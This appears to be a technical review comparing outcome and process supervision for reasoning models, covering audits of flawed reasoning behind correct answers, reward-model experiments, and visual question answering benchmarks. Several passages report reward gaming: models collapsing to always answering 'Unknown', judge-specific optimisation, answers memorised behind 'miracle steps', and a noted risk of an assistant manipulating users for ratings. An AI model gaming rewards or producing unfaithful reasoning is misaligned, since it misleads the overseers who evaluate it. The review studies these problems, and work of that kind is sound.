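| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 15 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 13 |

GPT-5 leads o4-mini by 4 questions on final answers and by 12 on answers with sound reasoning. Among right answers, 14% of GPT-5's and 48% of o4-mini's had unsound reasoning. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary problems, because the researchers chose questions that a weaker model had answered correctly through unsound reasoning. The samples are also small, so the 95% interval for GPT-5's rate runs from about 5% to 31%.

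The rates have probably fallen since 2024 for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8% is well below the 18.8% that the older models averaged on MATH, even though the 2025 competition problems are harder than most of MATH. But o3 was also a strong reasoning model, and its rate was no better than the older models' rate on OlympiadBench. Measuring the trend properly would require repeating the ProcessBench procedure on newer solvers, which none of these audits does.

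The audits also differ in what they count as an error. Mang and colleagues counted 131 flaws in solutions where their small model got the right answer, and sorted them into six types. Of these flaws, 73 were unchecked conditions, unproven assumptions, or general rules inferred from a few cases. These are gaps in justification more than false statements. ProcessBench counts such a gap as an error if it affects the solution's validity, while the judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* could overlook a limited number of minor omissions.

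*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses yet another definition of an error. Its annotators judged the final answer and the location of the first error separately, so a right answer with an error in the reasoning is one of four possible labels. They did not count an omitted derivation as an error, but they counted any false statement, even one that the model later corrected or that did not affect the result. A model that checks its work and fixes a mistake would therefore look worse than under a rule that ignores corrected errors, and one that skips hard derivations would look better than under a rule that counts omissions.

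Other recent studies used expert grading for different purposes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-examine answers marked wrong to see whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault, which can't reveal bad reasoning behind answers marked right. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) and *QEDBench* (2026) had people grade whole proofs. For *QEDBench*, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on university-level mathematics, each working only on problems in their own field. The need for so much expert time helps explain why there are so few audits of the newest models.

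### Steps that describe an image

When a question includes an image, a solution can also go wrong by describing things that aren't there. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Journey Before Destination* (2025). They split each solution into perception steps, which report what is in the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions from those reports. A perception step is faithful if the image supports it. Their main measure, the unfaithful perception rate, is the share of perception steps that are unfaithful.

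Two of the researchers labelled 300 of the solutions by hand, and the team used those labels to choose a judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to label the rest. They prompted it to describe the image in detail before labelling any steps. Its intraclass correlation with the human labels was 0.93 for identifying perception steps and 0.69 for faithfulness. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and the researchers considered anything above 0.6 acceptable.

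The correlation compares the number of unfaithful steps in each solution, not their positions. A judge that flagged the wrong step in every solution could still get a perfect score if its counts matched. The correlation is therefore better evidence for average rates than for claims about particular steps. Hand labels, such as those in VisualProcessBench, are safer for those claims.

The team tested four 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details.

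| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Unfaithful perception rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 50.7% | 11.8% |
| Ocean-R1 | 41.3% | 8.2% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| MM-Eureka | 30.7% | 6.9% |

Of the four models, the most accurate described the images least faithfully and the least accurate did so most faithfully. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness here. ThinkLite-VL shows the same mismatch across datasets. Its unfaithful perception rate was 13.4% on MMEvalPro, where its accuracy was 78.7%, and 8.4% on MMVP, where its accuracy was 35.0%. On HallusionBench, which is built around visual illusions and misleading questions, the rate was 22.0%.

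These rates cover perception steps in all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so they aren't comparable with the ProcessBench shares. The paper does include individual examples of right answers based on false descriptions, as well as a reverse case in which ThinkLite-VL describes the picture accurately but draws the wrong conclusion.

In that example, the error is in a reasoning step, which the faithfulness measure does not check. A wrong answer with no faulty step is much rarer. In ProcessBench, fewer than 1% of solutions had a wrong final answer but no step that the annotators marked as wrong, and Zheng and colleagues discarded them. A wrong answer therefore nearly always means that a step is wrong, but a developer cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model misread the image or reasoned badly from a correct reading.

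### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Annotators who find a wrong step can't tell from the text whether the model relied on it. In the baker's problem, solution B goes from a false 46 to a correct 28. Perhaps two slips cancelled out, or perhaps the model had already arrived at 28 or 7 and wrote a line that led there. The four written lines would be the same in either case. Uppaal and colleagues raise the same possibility for images, where a model may get its answer directly from its internal representation of the picture and write the steps afterwards as a justification.

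Mang and colleagues looked for evidence of such shortcuts in their study of "miracle steps", where a solution jumps from a muddled or invalid derivation to the correct result. They made their model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For comparison, 64 different random guesses at an AIME problem, whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, would include the correct answer 6.4% of the time.

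For problems where the model wrote a miracle step, the figure was 83%, against 63% for those with other kinds of flaw. The researchers think the model memorised many of these answers during training, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. A right answer in the top 64 also doesn't prove that the model used it when writing a particular solution.

Changing the steps tests their effect on the answer more directly than reading them does. Uppaal and colleagues had a second model flag unfaithful perception steps as ThinkLite-VL wrote them, and made ThinkLite-VL rewrite each one before continuing. On HallusionBench, the unfaithful perception rate fell from 22.0% to 7.9% and accuracy rose from 55.3% to 64.3%, which suggests that at least some of the false descriptions had been leading to wrong answers. On MMVP, OpenVLThinker's rate fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, but its accuracy showed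 no improvement. It went from 50.7% to 47.7%, a 3-point drop that could easily be chance on 300 questions.

### Whether rewarding the reasoning removes the errors

To see how the choice of reward changes a model, researchers have to train two models with different rewards and audit both. Mang and colleagues did this with two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model. They rewarded one only for correct final answers. The other received a score from 0 to 10 from a reward model that compared its whole solution with a checklist written for that problem. The checklist score rewards reasoning, but it isn't process supervision in the strict sense because the individual steps get no labels.

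| Flaw in solutions with right answers | Trained on answers | Trained on checklist scores |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Unchecked conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Three of these flaws became less common, with miracle steps falling by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, which the researchers attribute to solutions being longer and more detailed, so that they contain more places where a mistake can occur.

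The judge model that did the counting, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the checklists and supplied the scores used to train the reward model. The checklist-trained model may therefore have learned to satisfy this particular judge. However, Mang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators and found no bias towards the checklist-trained model.

Final answers alone would have separated these two models. On the 2024 AIME, the answer-trained model reached the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on 57.9% of problems, compared with 83.9% for the other model. When the solution also had to pass the judge's check, the shares fell to 26.7% and 62.6%. Checking the reasoning widened the gap from 26 to 36 percentage points but did not change the ranking.

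Human audits provide much less evidence about training. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports a hand check of ten outputs each from an outcome-trained model and a model trained with PRoSFI, which rewards reasoning whose steps a program can verify. Eight of the outcome-trained model's outputs contained invalid deductions, compared with five of the PRoSFI model's. A difference of three could easily arise by chance in samples this small, and the check was meant to test an automatic judge, not to compare the two kinds of training.

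## Controlled comparisons on text tasks

A fair test of outcome against process supervision would change only the labels and keep the base model, the problems, the training solutions and the method of choosing an answer the same. Researchers rarely manage this, because step labels tend to come with different solutions or a different way of training. Not all researchers checked the reasoning afterwards, but some who did found a much larger difference between the two kinds of supervision than the final answers had suggested.

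### Similar accuracy, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues built every system in their GSM8K experiments from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. Their most outcome-based system learned only from final answers. It started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers then trained the model on only the solutions that reached the right answer. They ran five rounds of this and used the best model. They trained their most process-based system with supervised fine-tuning, teaching it to imitate the step-by-step solutions that people had written for GSM8K.

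At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. The outcome-trained system got 23.5% of the questions wrong and the process-trained one 22.3%, a difference of about 16 questions out of 1,319. Annotators then read solutions that had reached the right answer and found mistakes in 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained system and 11.4% of those from the process-trained one.

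Someone who looked only at final answers would probably choose outcome supervision because it requires much less labeling. A final answer takes one to four tokens (words or parts of words) to write, while a worked solution takes hundreds.

The researchers also replaced the majority vote with a reward model. The last column below roughly estimates how often each system was right for sound reasons. It is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of those reached without mistakes in the reasoning.

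| Solver's training | Selection | Right answers | Flawed, among right answers | Right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 76.5% | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 77.7% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| Final answers | ORM | 83.4% | 12.4% | 73.1% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 85.2% | 4.4% | 81.5% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 85.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% |

With majority voting, the two solvers are about 1 point apart on right answers and about 7 points apart on right answers with sound reasoning. With ORM selection, the gaps are about 2 and 8 points.

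The exact rates are uncertain because the two annotators who read each solution often disagreed. The rates in the first two rows fall to 7.9% and 4.8% when only mistakes reported by both annotators count, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% when a report from either is enough. The outcome-trained solver did worse by both standards, but with 200 solutions from each system, the smaller gap could be due to chance.

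The two solvers also differed in more than their labels, since one learned by imitating human solutions and the other learned from its own successful attempts. Imitating good worked solutions may help a solver write better ones whether or not the individual steps are rewarded.

The last two rows of the table make a cleaner comparison because they use the same solver and change only the reward model. The ORM and the PRM performed almost equally on both answers and reasoning. This may be partly because the researchers had human labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they started the PRM from the trained ORM and adjusted it slightly. They also used weighted voting, in which a popular answer can win under either reward model.

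Uesato and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the ORM had learned to check steps by itself. Its predictions for individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Some of that difference is expected, because if a solution goes wrong in its last line, the final-answer label marks the correct first line as bad too, and no reward model could predict that in advance. But the researchers found similar results when they looked only at the final step. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer.

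Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with flawed reasoning fell from 11.4% to 4.4% when solutions were chosen by the outcome reward model (ORM) instead of by majority vote. Since all of these solutions had correct answers, the ORM's scores must have depended on something besides the answer.

The ORM also worked as a training reward. When the researchers trained the few-shot solver on solutions the ORM rated highly, instead of on all those with right answers, its flawed share fell from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human step labels. Outcome labels can therefore produce fairly sound reasoning if a reward model trained on them learns to recognize it.

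Mathematics may be unusual in that a wrong step normally leads to a wrong answer, so final-answer labels carry a lot of information about the steps. On GSM8K in particular, the human audits found that correct answers were rarely reached through wrong steps. The researchers warn that in other domains bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into giving it higher ratings.

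The two solvers' final-answer error rates differed more clearly when the researchers let each system decline to answer the 30% of questions where the reward model was least confident. The error rate on the remaining questions fell about fivefold for the solver trained on human solutions (from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM) but only about threefold for the one trained on final answers. The researchers think a reward model's confidence is more accurate when the steps are reliable, but they didn't test this.

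### Where accuracy did separate them

Lightman and colleagues compared reward models on the harder MATH problems and found that process supervision beat outcome supervision even when measured only by final answers. A single solver, fine-tuned from GPT-4, wrote all the candidate solutions and was never trained on the reward models' scores.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on 100 random solutions to each problem and a process reward model (PRM) on PRM800K, which has 75,000 labelled solutions to 12,000 problems. Those problems include 4,500 from the MATH test set, so the evaluation used the remaining 500. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM beat both for every number of candidate solutions per problem, and its lead grew as that number increased.

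The same ranking held overall on 234 questions from recent American school exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from mathematics competitions. With 100 candidates per question, the PRM chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. But on the calculus questions, the ORM was right 68.9% of the time, well below majority voting at 80.0%.

A difference in accuracy was easier to see in this experiment than in the GSM8K study for three reasons. The problems were harder, so more pools contained both right and wrong answers. The pools were also larger, which reveals weaknesses in a reward model that don't show up with only a few candidates. Finally, the researchers took the single highest-scoring solution instead of a weighted vote, so an answer gained no advantage from appearing in many solutions.

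The ORM's training labels were probably less accurate as well. Final-answer checking labels a solution as good whenever its answer is right, even if its steps contain errors. ProcessBench's annotators found such errors over five times as often among right answers on MATH as on GSM8K, though different solvers wrote those solutions, so the ratio is only a guide. An ORM trained on many solutions like solution B learns to give high scores to bad arithmetic, which usually leads to wrong answers.

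This large-scale comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the PRM and ORM were also trained on different solutions. The researchers mostly had annotators label solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since these were certain to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a separate experiment, they estimated that a similar selection method was as effective as using 2.6 times as much data. The ORM's training solutions weren't selected this way, but there were about ten times as many of them. Nobody knows how far these two advantages cancel out.

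They therefore ran a second comparison with smaller models, which had received about 200 times less pretraining computation. Human labels would have cost too much, so they had the large PRM supply them. They took the same solutions and labelled them in three ways:

- by checking the final answer;
- by using the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution;
- by using the large PRM's verdict on each step.

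A final-answer check would mark Solution B from the baker's problem correct. An accurate verdict on the whole solution would mark it incorrect, and accurate step labels would also locate the error in "8 × 6 = 46". The difference in results between the first two kinds of label therefore measures the harm done by false positives (flawed solutions that the labelling method accepts), while the difference between the last two measures the value of knowing where the error is.

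More detailed supervision did better in both comparisons. Reward models trained on step labels were the best at choosing from 500 candidate solutions, whether the researchers used one training solution per problem or 200. Models trained on whole-solution verdicts came next, followed by those trained on final answers. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the results.

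How much credit process supervision deserves depends on which outcome labels are the fair comparison. Lightman and colleagues prefer the whole-solution verdicts, arguing that false positives are "arguably over-emphasized in the MATH dataset", but they leave the judgment to readers. Their preference works against their own conclusion, because process supervision has a smaller lead in that comparison. The final-answer check is the relevant alternative for a developer deciding how to train on MATH, who would otherwise use it. The whole-solution verdicts are better for testing whether locating errors helps in general.

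The experiment is the strongest evidence that final-answer accuracy can detect a difference between the two kinds of supervision. However, detecting it required a labeller that was itself a large model trained on hundreds of thousands of human step labels. The researchers graded the chosen solutions automatically, by their answers, so the results show that process supervision finds right answers more often, but not whether its solutions are sounder.

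### Better at finding errors, no better at choosing

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Their PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels had slightly higher average best-of-8 accuracy than the one trained on PRM800K's human labels (65.9% against 64.9%), but a much lower average F1 on ProcessBench (40.1 against 56.5).

The averages hide a lot of variation. Most of the Monte Carlo model's advantage in accuracy comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math, where it leads by 4.8 points. On the other six its average lead is about 0.4 points. The F1 scores vary with difficulty instead:

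| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Judge model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The model trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best at finding errors on grade-school problems and the worst on olympiad problems. The human labels covered only MATH problems, but the model trained on them also did best on the two harder sets.

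The researchers give three causes for the mismatch between accuracy and F1. One is that many of the candidate solutions with right answers contain flawed steps, as the researchers' audit found, so a good PRM can lose accuracy by rejecting them.

Many PRMs avoid that penalty because they fail to detect the flaws. To measure this, the researchers tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The totals below follow from the percentages they reported for each problem set.

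| PRM | Training labels | Errors identified, of 521 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 19 (4%) |
| 7B, PRM800K | Human | 174 (33%) |
| 7B, their released model | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 290 (56%) |
| 72B, their released model | Monte Carlo and judge in agreement | 342 (66%) |

The researchers' own averages differ slightly (3.8%, 38.2%, 53.9% and 58.1%) because they weight the four problem sets equally, although GSM8K supplies only 7 of the 521 cases. Seven other publicly available PRMs of similar size or smaller averaged between 9.7% and 27.8%. Among models trained on Monte Carlo, judge and human labels, the ranking on these cases was the reverse of the ranking by best-of-8 accuracy.

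The remaining cause the researchers give is that some PRMs mostly score the answer, as with the four public PRMs that often gave the final step their lowest score. They attribute this to developers tuning PRMs to do well in best-of-N tests. But the labels could have had the same effect without that tuning. One of the four models learned from Monte Carlo labels, and two others derived their step scores from a model trained on whole-solution labels. A score that predicts the final result will be most decisive once the solution states that result. The researchers' own released models gave the final step the lowest score much less often.

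These explanations fit the results but don't fully account for them, because tolerance can't be the Monte Carlo model's only weakness. On OlympiadBench it located just 12.7% of the first errors, as a lenient model would, but it also reported errors in 58.7% of the solutions that had none. Monte Carlo labelling can cause such false alarms when the completer is too weak for the problem.

The training solutions also differed. Models from the Qwen family wrote both the 860,000 training solutions and the test candidates, whereas a model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K. A PRM may choose better among solutions that resemble its training data. The model trained on a judge's labels used the same 860,000 solutions and reached 65.3% accuracy, so about 0.4 points of the one-point difference don't depend on Monte Carlo labels. Switching from the judge's labels to Monte Carlo labels adds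 the other 0.6 points but lowers the average F1 by 6.4 points. The reversal therefore remains when only the labels change, but it is smaller.

The ranking by best-of-8 accuracy isn't stable either. In an earlier attempt, Zhang and colleagues trained two PRMs on Monte Carlo labels from a larger set of solutions. The one trained on hard labels scored 65.5% in best-of-8 selection, above the human-labelled model, and the one trained on soft labels scored 64.4%, below it. Both had an average F1 of 40.2, about 16 points lower than the human-labelled model. The small change from hard to soft labels therefore reversed the ranking by accuracy but not the ranking by F1. The safest reading is that best-of-8 accuracy barely responded to a large difference in error-finding, not that worse error-finders reliably score higher.

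Majority voting scored 66.2% on the same pools, above every PRM mentioned so far. The 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers eventually released was the first of its size to beat it, with 67.6% accuracy and an F1 of 73.5. They trained it only on solutions where the Monte Carlo and judge labels agreed about the error. Its results show that better error-finding need not reduce accuracy. But its F1 was 33 points higher than the Monte Carlo model's, while its accuracy was less than 2 points higher, so even a large improvement in checking steps had only a small effect on the choice of answers.

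### Outcome rewards that stop teaching

When the solver itself trains on the rewards, they have another job, which is to give it something to learn from. Several recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several solutions to the same question and learns from how they compare. If solution i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

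Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When every solution in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on their GraphLA problems. Each problem lists relationships between the prices of restaurant dishes and asks for one price, which the model has to find by solving a chain of equations. The problems had 15 prices and chains of 5 to 14 steps. In half of them, the researchers removed a necessary link, so the right response is "Unknown".

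| Training | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-0.6B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 9.8% | 8.4% | 0.7% |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| The same, with a correct solution added to each group | 65.7% | 60.6% | 99.3% |
| Outcome rewards, easier problems first | 94.1% | 50.0% | 97.1% |

Outcome rewards raised accuracy from below 10% to exactly 50% only because all three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time. This answer was right for every unanswerable problem and wrong for every answerable one.

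The formula explains why they would stay there. Once a model always answers "Unknown", its attempts at each problem are either all right or all wrong, so they earn equal rewards apart from a small length term, and the advantages vanish. Overall accuracy can't distinguish this from reasoning correctly through half the problems, but separate scores for the answerable and unanswerable problems can.

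To prevent the collapse, the researchers added a correct worked solution to each group, so that at least one member always received a good reward. This method, called ANCHOR, helped all three models, but it is closer to imitation than to process supervision because nobody labels the model's own steps.

In the last row of the table, training began with easier problems that had only five prices, and outcome rewards alone took two of the three models above 94%. Those models needed to get some problems right early on, and after that the final answer was enough to learn from. This is a reason not to blame outcome rewards themselves, and it fits the theoretical argument that gaps between outcome and process supervision may come from the training algorithm. The smallest model still collapsed, and the 3-billion-parameter model also failed when its easier problems had eight prices instead of five,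 so the remedy depends on careful tuning.

The collapse did not occur on a second set of problems, which asked whether a conclusion followed from a list of logical rules. With outcome rewards alone, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 78.3% on these problems, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Step rewards for a very small model

Giving partial credit for steps is another way to keep the rewards in a group from being equal. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested this with GRPO on GSM8K, using a model of only half a billion parameters. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) Their outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than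 one and a half times as long as the reference. They also mixed the two:

R = λ × process reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward

The table covers the two pure rewards and the mixture with 90% process reward. Accuracy is measured on the full test set, but the other measures come from 45 selected questions.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Steps matching the reference | Average deviation from reference length |
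|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% | 3.5 steps |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% | 3.6 steps |

Palandye and colleagues found that process rewards led to final-answer accuracy 10 points higher than outcome rewards did. They write in their abstract that process rewards also produced more valid steps and lengths closer to the reference, but their tables show the reverse. The process-only model had the highest accuracy and the worst score on every measure of reasoning. Its steps matched the reference less often than those of the outcome-only model, even though it had been rewarded for matching the reference.

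Process-only training produced valid solutions to 22% of the 45 questions and outcome-only training to 40%, a difference of 8 solutions, which is too small to settle whether process-only training was worse. The gap between process-only training and the mixed reward is harder to dismiss, at 10 valid solutions against 27, even though their accuracies were less than 3 points apart.

The reward formula suggests how accuracy and sound reasoning could diverge. It measures resemblance to one particular solution, so the reward can be higher for a flawed solution than for a sound one. Suppose that the reference solution to the baker's problem produces 48, 28 and 7, and that the program compares the number each calculation produces. Solution B produces 46, 28 and 7, so it earns 2/3. Another student works out 48, then splits both the baked rolls and the sold ones among the friends: 48 ÷ 4 = 12, 20 ÷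 4 = 5, and 12 − 5 = 7. Every line is right, but at most two of the four numbers match, so this solution earns no more than 1/2.

The process reward may still have improved accuracy by being more informative. A weak model often gets all five of its attempts at a problem wrong, and under the outcome reward it learns nothing from them. The process reward can still give a near miss a higher score than a hopeless attempt. Step rewards would then help the model learn, but the gain in accuracy would not be evidence of better reasoning.

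These figures all come from single training runs, and the researchers call the 10-point gap indicative only. The mixture with 10% process reward reached 49.3%, 4.5 points below outcome-only training. They attribute this drop to conflicting signals, but it could equally reflect variation of several points between runs, which would make the 10-point gap less certain too.

### Fewer flawed searches among right answers

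Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, kept much more of the experiment fixed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches a collection of documents and bases its answer on what it finds. Many of their questions require combining facts from several documents. A model can search for the wrong person, read an irrelevant page and still answer correctly, perhaps from memory.

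The researchers had the model explore a branching set of possible next steps for each training question. They ranked the alternatives at each branch by

V = Q + α × r

where Q reflects how good the final answers reached through that step were, r is a PRM's verdict on the step (1 for good, 0 for bad) and α sets how much the verdict counts. They then trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked step in each pair. Their main system used α = 0.3. For comparison, they trained an outcome-only version on pairs from the same branching sets, with the same settings but without the PRM's verdicts.

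The comparison used 500 questions from each of three question sets and counted how many right answers rested on at least one flawed step before the final one. The last column is derived from the reported figures. Search-R1, StepSearch and ReasonRAG are earlier systems.

| System | Right answers (of 1,500) | With a flawed earlier step | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-Step | 474 | 26.8% | 347 |
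| Outcome-only version | 447 | 40.3% | 267 |
| StepSearch | 457 | 33.0% | 306 |
| Search-R1 | 439 | 33.3% | 293 |
| ReasonRAG | 430 | 21.6% | 337 |

Using the PRM's verdicts increased the number of right answers by 27 and the number of right answers without a flawed step by 80. Final-answer accuracy was higher for the better system, but it understated the difference. It also misranked the outcome-only version above Search-R1 and ReasonRAG, both of which gave more right answers without a flawed step.

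As the researchers intended, using the PRM's verdicts lowered the share of preferred training examples that reached a right answer through a flawed step, from 19.8% to 10.7%.

The evaluation's weak point is its judge, the model QwQ-32B. It marked flawed steps without knowing which system had produced them, but it used the same written criteria it had used to label the PRM's training data. PRO-Step was therefore trained toward the standard used to evaluate it, and some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

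The researchers tested the judge by having Claude Opus 4.7 label 500 steps independently. The two models agreed on 81% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 overall, 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The flawed-step rate leaves out the final answer, so it depends on the kinds of step where the judges agreed least. In a smaller check, the researchers' own labels for 50 solutions matched the judge's on 84% of steps.

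The criteria also count a step as bad unless it makes a verifiable contribution, so a repeated search is a flaw even though it contains no false statement. Rates of 27% or 40% therefore can't be compared with the error rates in audits of mathematics.

ReasonRAG complicates the argument for judging steps directly. According to Kim and colleagues, it scores each step by the final answers it leads to, but it had the lowest flawed-step rate of the five systems. Its difference from PRO-Step could be chance (p = 0.071). ReasonRAG gave fewer right answers than PRO-Step but almost as many without a flawed step, so rewards derived from outcomes don't always lead to careless searching.

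The accuracy gain is also less certain than the drop in flawed steps. Across five benchmarks, exact-match accuracy rose from 32.7% in the outcome-only version to 34.5% when the PRM's verdicts were added with α at 0.3. But it fell to 31.4% with α at 0.5, and was 33.4% at 1.0. With only the 0.5 result, step verdicts would have appeared to hurt accuracy.

### What each design can show

| Comparison | What the researchers varied | What else differed | How they checked the reasoning |
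|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, solvers | Final answers or human solutions | Own attempts or imitation | People read right-answer solutions |
| Uesato and colleagues, reward models | Outcome or step labels | The PRM started from the ORM | People read right-answer solutions |
| Lightman and colleagues, small models | Outcome or step labels | Nothing by design | No check on the chosen solutions |
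| Zhang and colleagues, same solutions | Monte Carlo or judge labels | Nothing by design | Error-finding on other solutions |
| Palandye and colleagues | The reward formula | Only step rewards used the reference steps | Measures on 45 questions |
| Kim and colleagues | PRM verdicts in the training pairs | Nothing by design | A judge applying the training criteria |

Comparing reward models on a fixed pool of solutions can show which labels produce a better selector, but not how a solver would change if it trained on the scores, because these comparisons don't train the solver. A reward model that selects poorly might still provide a useful training signal, and one that selects well might have flaws that a solver would learn to exploit.

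Training the solver answers that question but introduces new explanations. Step rewards may help because they reward sound reasoning, or only because they arrive more often. The GSM8K experiment with the half-billion-parameter model doesn't separate these explanations, and its reasoning measures suggest that the second is plausible. The outcome-only version of PRO-Step is a better control because both versions learned from preferences between individual steps and differed only in how the researchers ranked those steps.

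A more decisive experiment would combine two of these designs. Researchers would label the same solutions by outcome and by process, as Lightman's team did with their smaller models, and then have people read the solutions with correct final answers that each reward model chose, as Uesato's team did. They could also train a solver on each reward model's scores and have people read its solutions, which would test how the two kinds of supervision affect writing solutions as well as choosing them.

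## Standard visual question answering suites as tests of reward models

Researchers have also compared outcome and process scoring on visual question answering (VQA) suites, which are sets of questions about images graded only on the final answer. Other researchers had built these suites to test vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. The designers have put a lot of work into removing questions that a model can answer without the image, but a solution can still reach the right answer through a false description or a bad inference.

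### How the suites score answers

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) wanted a task that required a detailed understanding of images and could be scored automatically. Image captioning, a popular task at the time, was hard to score this way, and a rough idea of the scene was often enough to write a passable caption. For *VQA*, they asked crowd workers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that anyone looking at the picture could answer. This produced about 760,000 questions on 250,000 images.

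Ten other workers answered each question. If n of them gave the same answer as the model, the model's score on that question is

min(n/3, 1)

An answer earns full marks if at least three workers gave it, and a third of the marks if only one did. About 89% of the workers' answers to questions about photographs were a single word, which made exact matching practical but left no reasoning to mark.

Many newer suites use multiple-choice questions instead. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with images such as charts, diagrams and chemical structures. A model may write a page of working before it chooses an option, but only the option affects its score.

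### Answers that don't need the image

The VQA workers had instructions to ask only questions that required the image. A model could do fairly well without it anyway.

| Who answers | Sees the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A program that always says "yes" | No | 29.7% |
| People | No | 40.8% |
| A model given only the question | No | 50.4% |
| The same kind of model given both | Yes | 57.8% |
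| People | Yes | 83.3% |

The question-only model did better than people who couldn't see the image, probably because it had learned which answers were common for each type of question. On yes-or-no questions, adding the image raised the model's accuracy by only 2 points.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) describes some of the patterns a model could learn. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". The workers who wrote the questions could see the picture, so they tended to ask about things in it. As a result, answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%.

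To remove these patterns, they showed workers 24 similar images for each question and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the images must give the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong. On the balanced set, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 41.4% for a question-only model and from 60.4% to 54.2% for the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge.

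The question-only score couldn't have fallen to zero, because a model that gives one answer to both images can still be right about half the time. The pairing was also incomplete, since workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the second image turned out to have the same answer as the first.

The same weakness reappeared in the multiple-choice suites. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, give the example "What is the capital of Nebraska?", which needs no picture. One vision-language model, Sphinx-X-MoE, scored 44.8% on MMMU with the images and 43.6% without them. The paper calls this difference, here only 1.2 points, the multimodal gain.

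They also define multimodal leakage, which compares the model's accuracy without images to that of the language model it was built from:

leakage = max(0, accuracy without images − accuracy of the original language model)

For Sphinx-X-MoE, the gap is 43.6 − 25.7 = 17.9 points, which they interpret as a sign that test questions had got into its training data. But the original language model's score rose from 25.7% to 35.1% when its prompt included two example questions with answers, and using the higher score would cut the gap to 8.5 points. About half of the gap may therefore come from the original model refusing to answer or using the wrong format.

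To build a suite that did require images, Chen and colleagues gave 22,401 questions from six existing suites to eight language models that couldn't see the pictures. They dropped every question that more than two of the models answered correctly, which left 11,607, and three experts then helped choose 1,500 of those by hand. On the resulting suite, MMStar, no text-only model scored above 26.4%, compared with 24.6% for random choice. Fourteen of these models had played no part in the filtering, and they too did no better than about chance. Their scores are better evidence than those of the eight filtering models, because the researchers had kept only questions that most of those eight got wrong.

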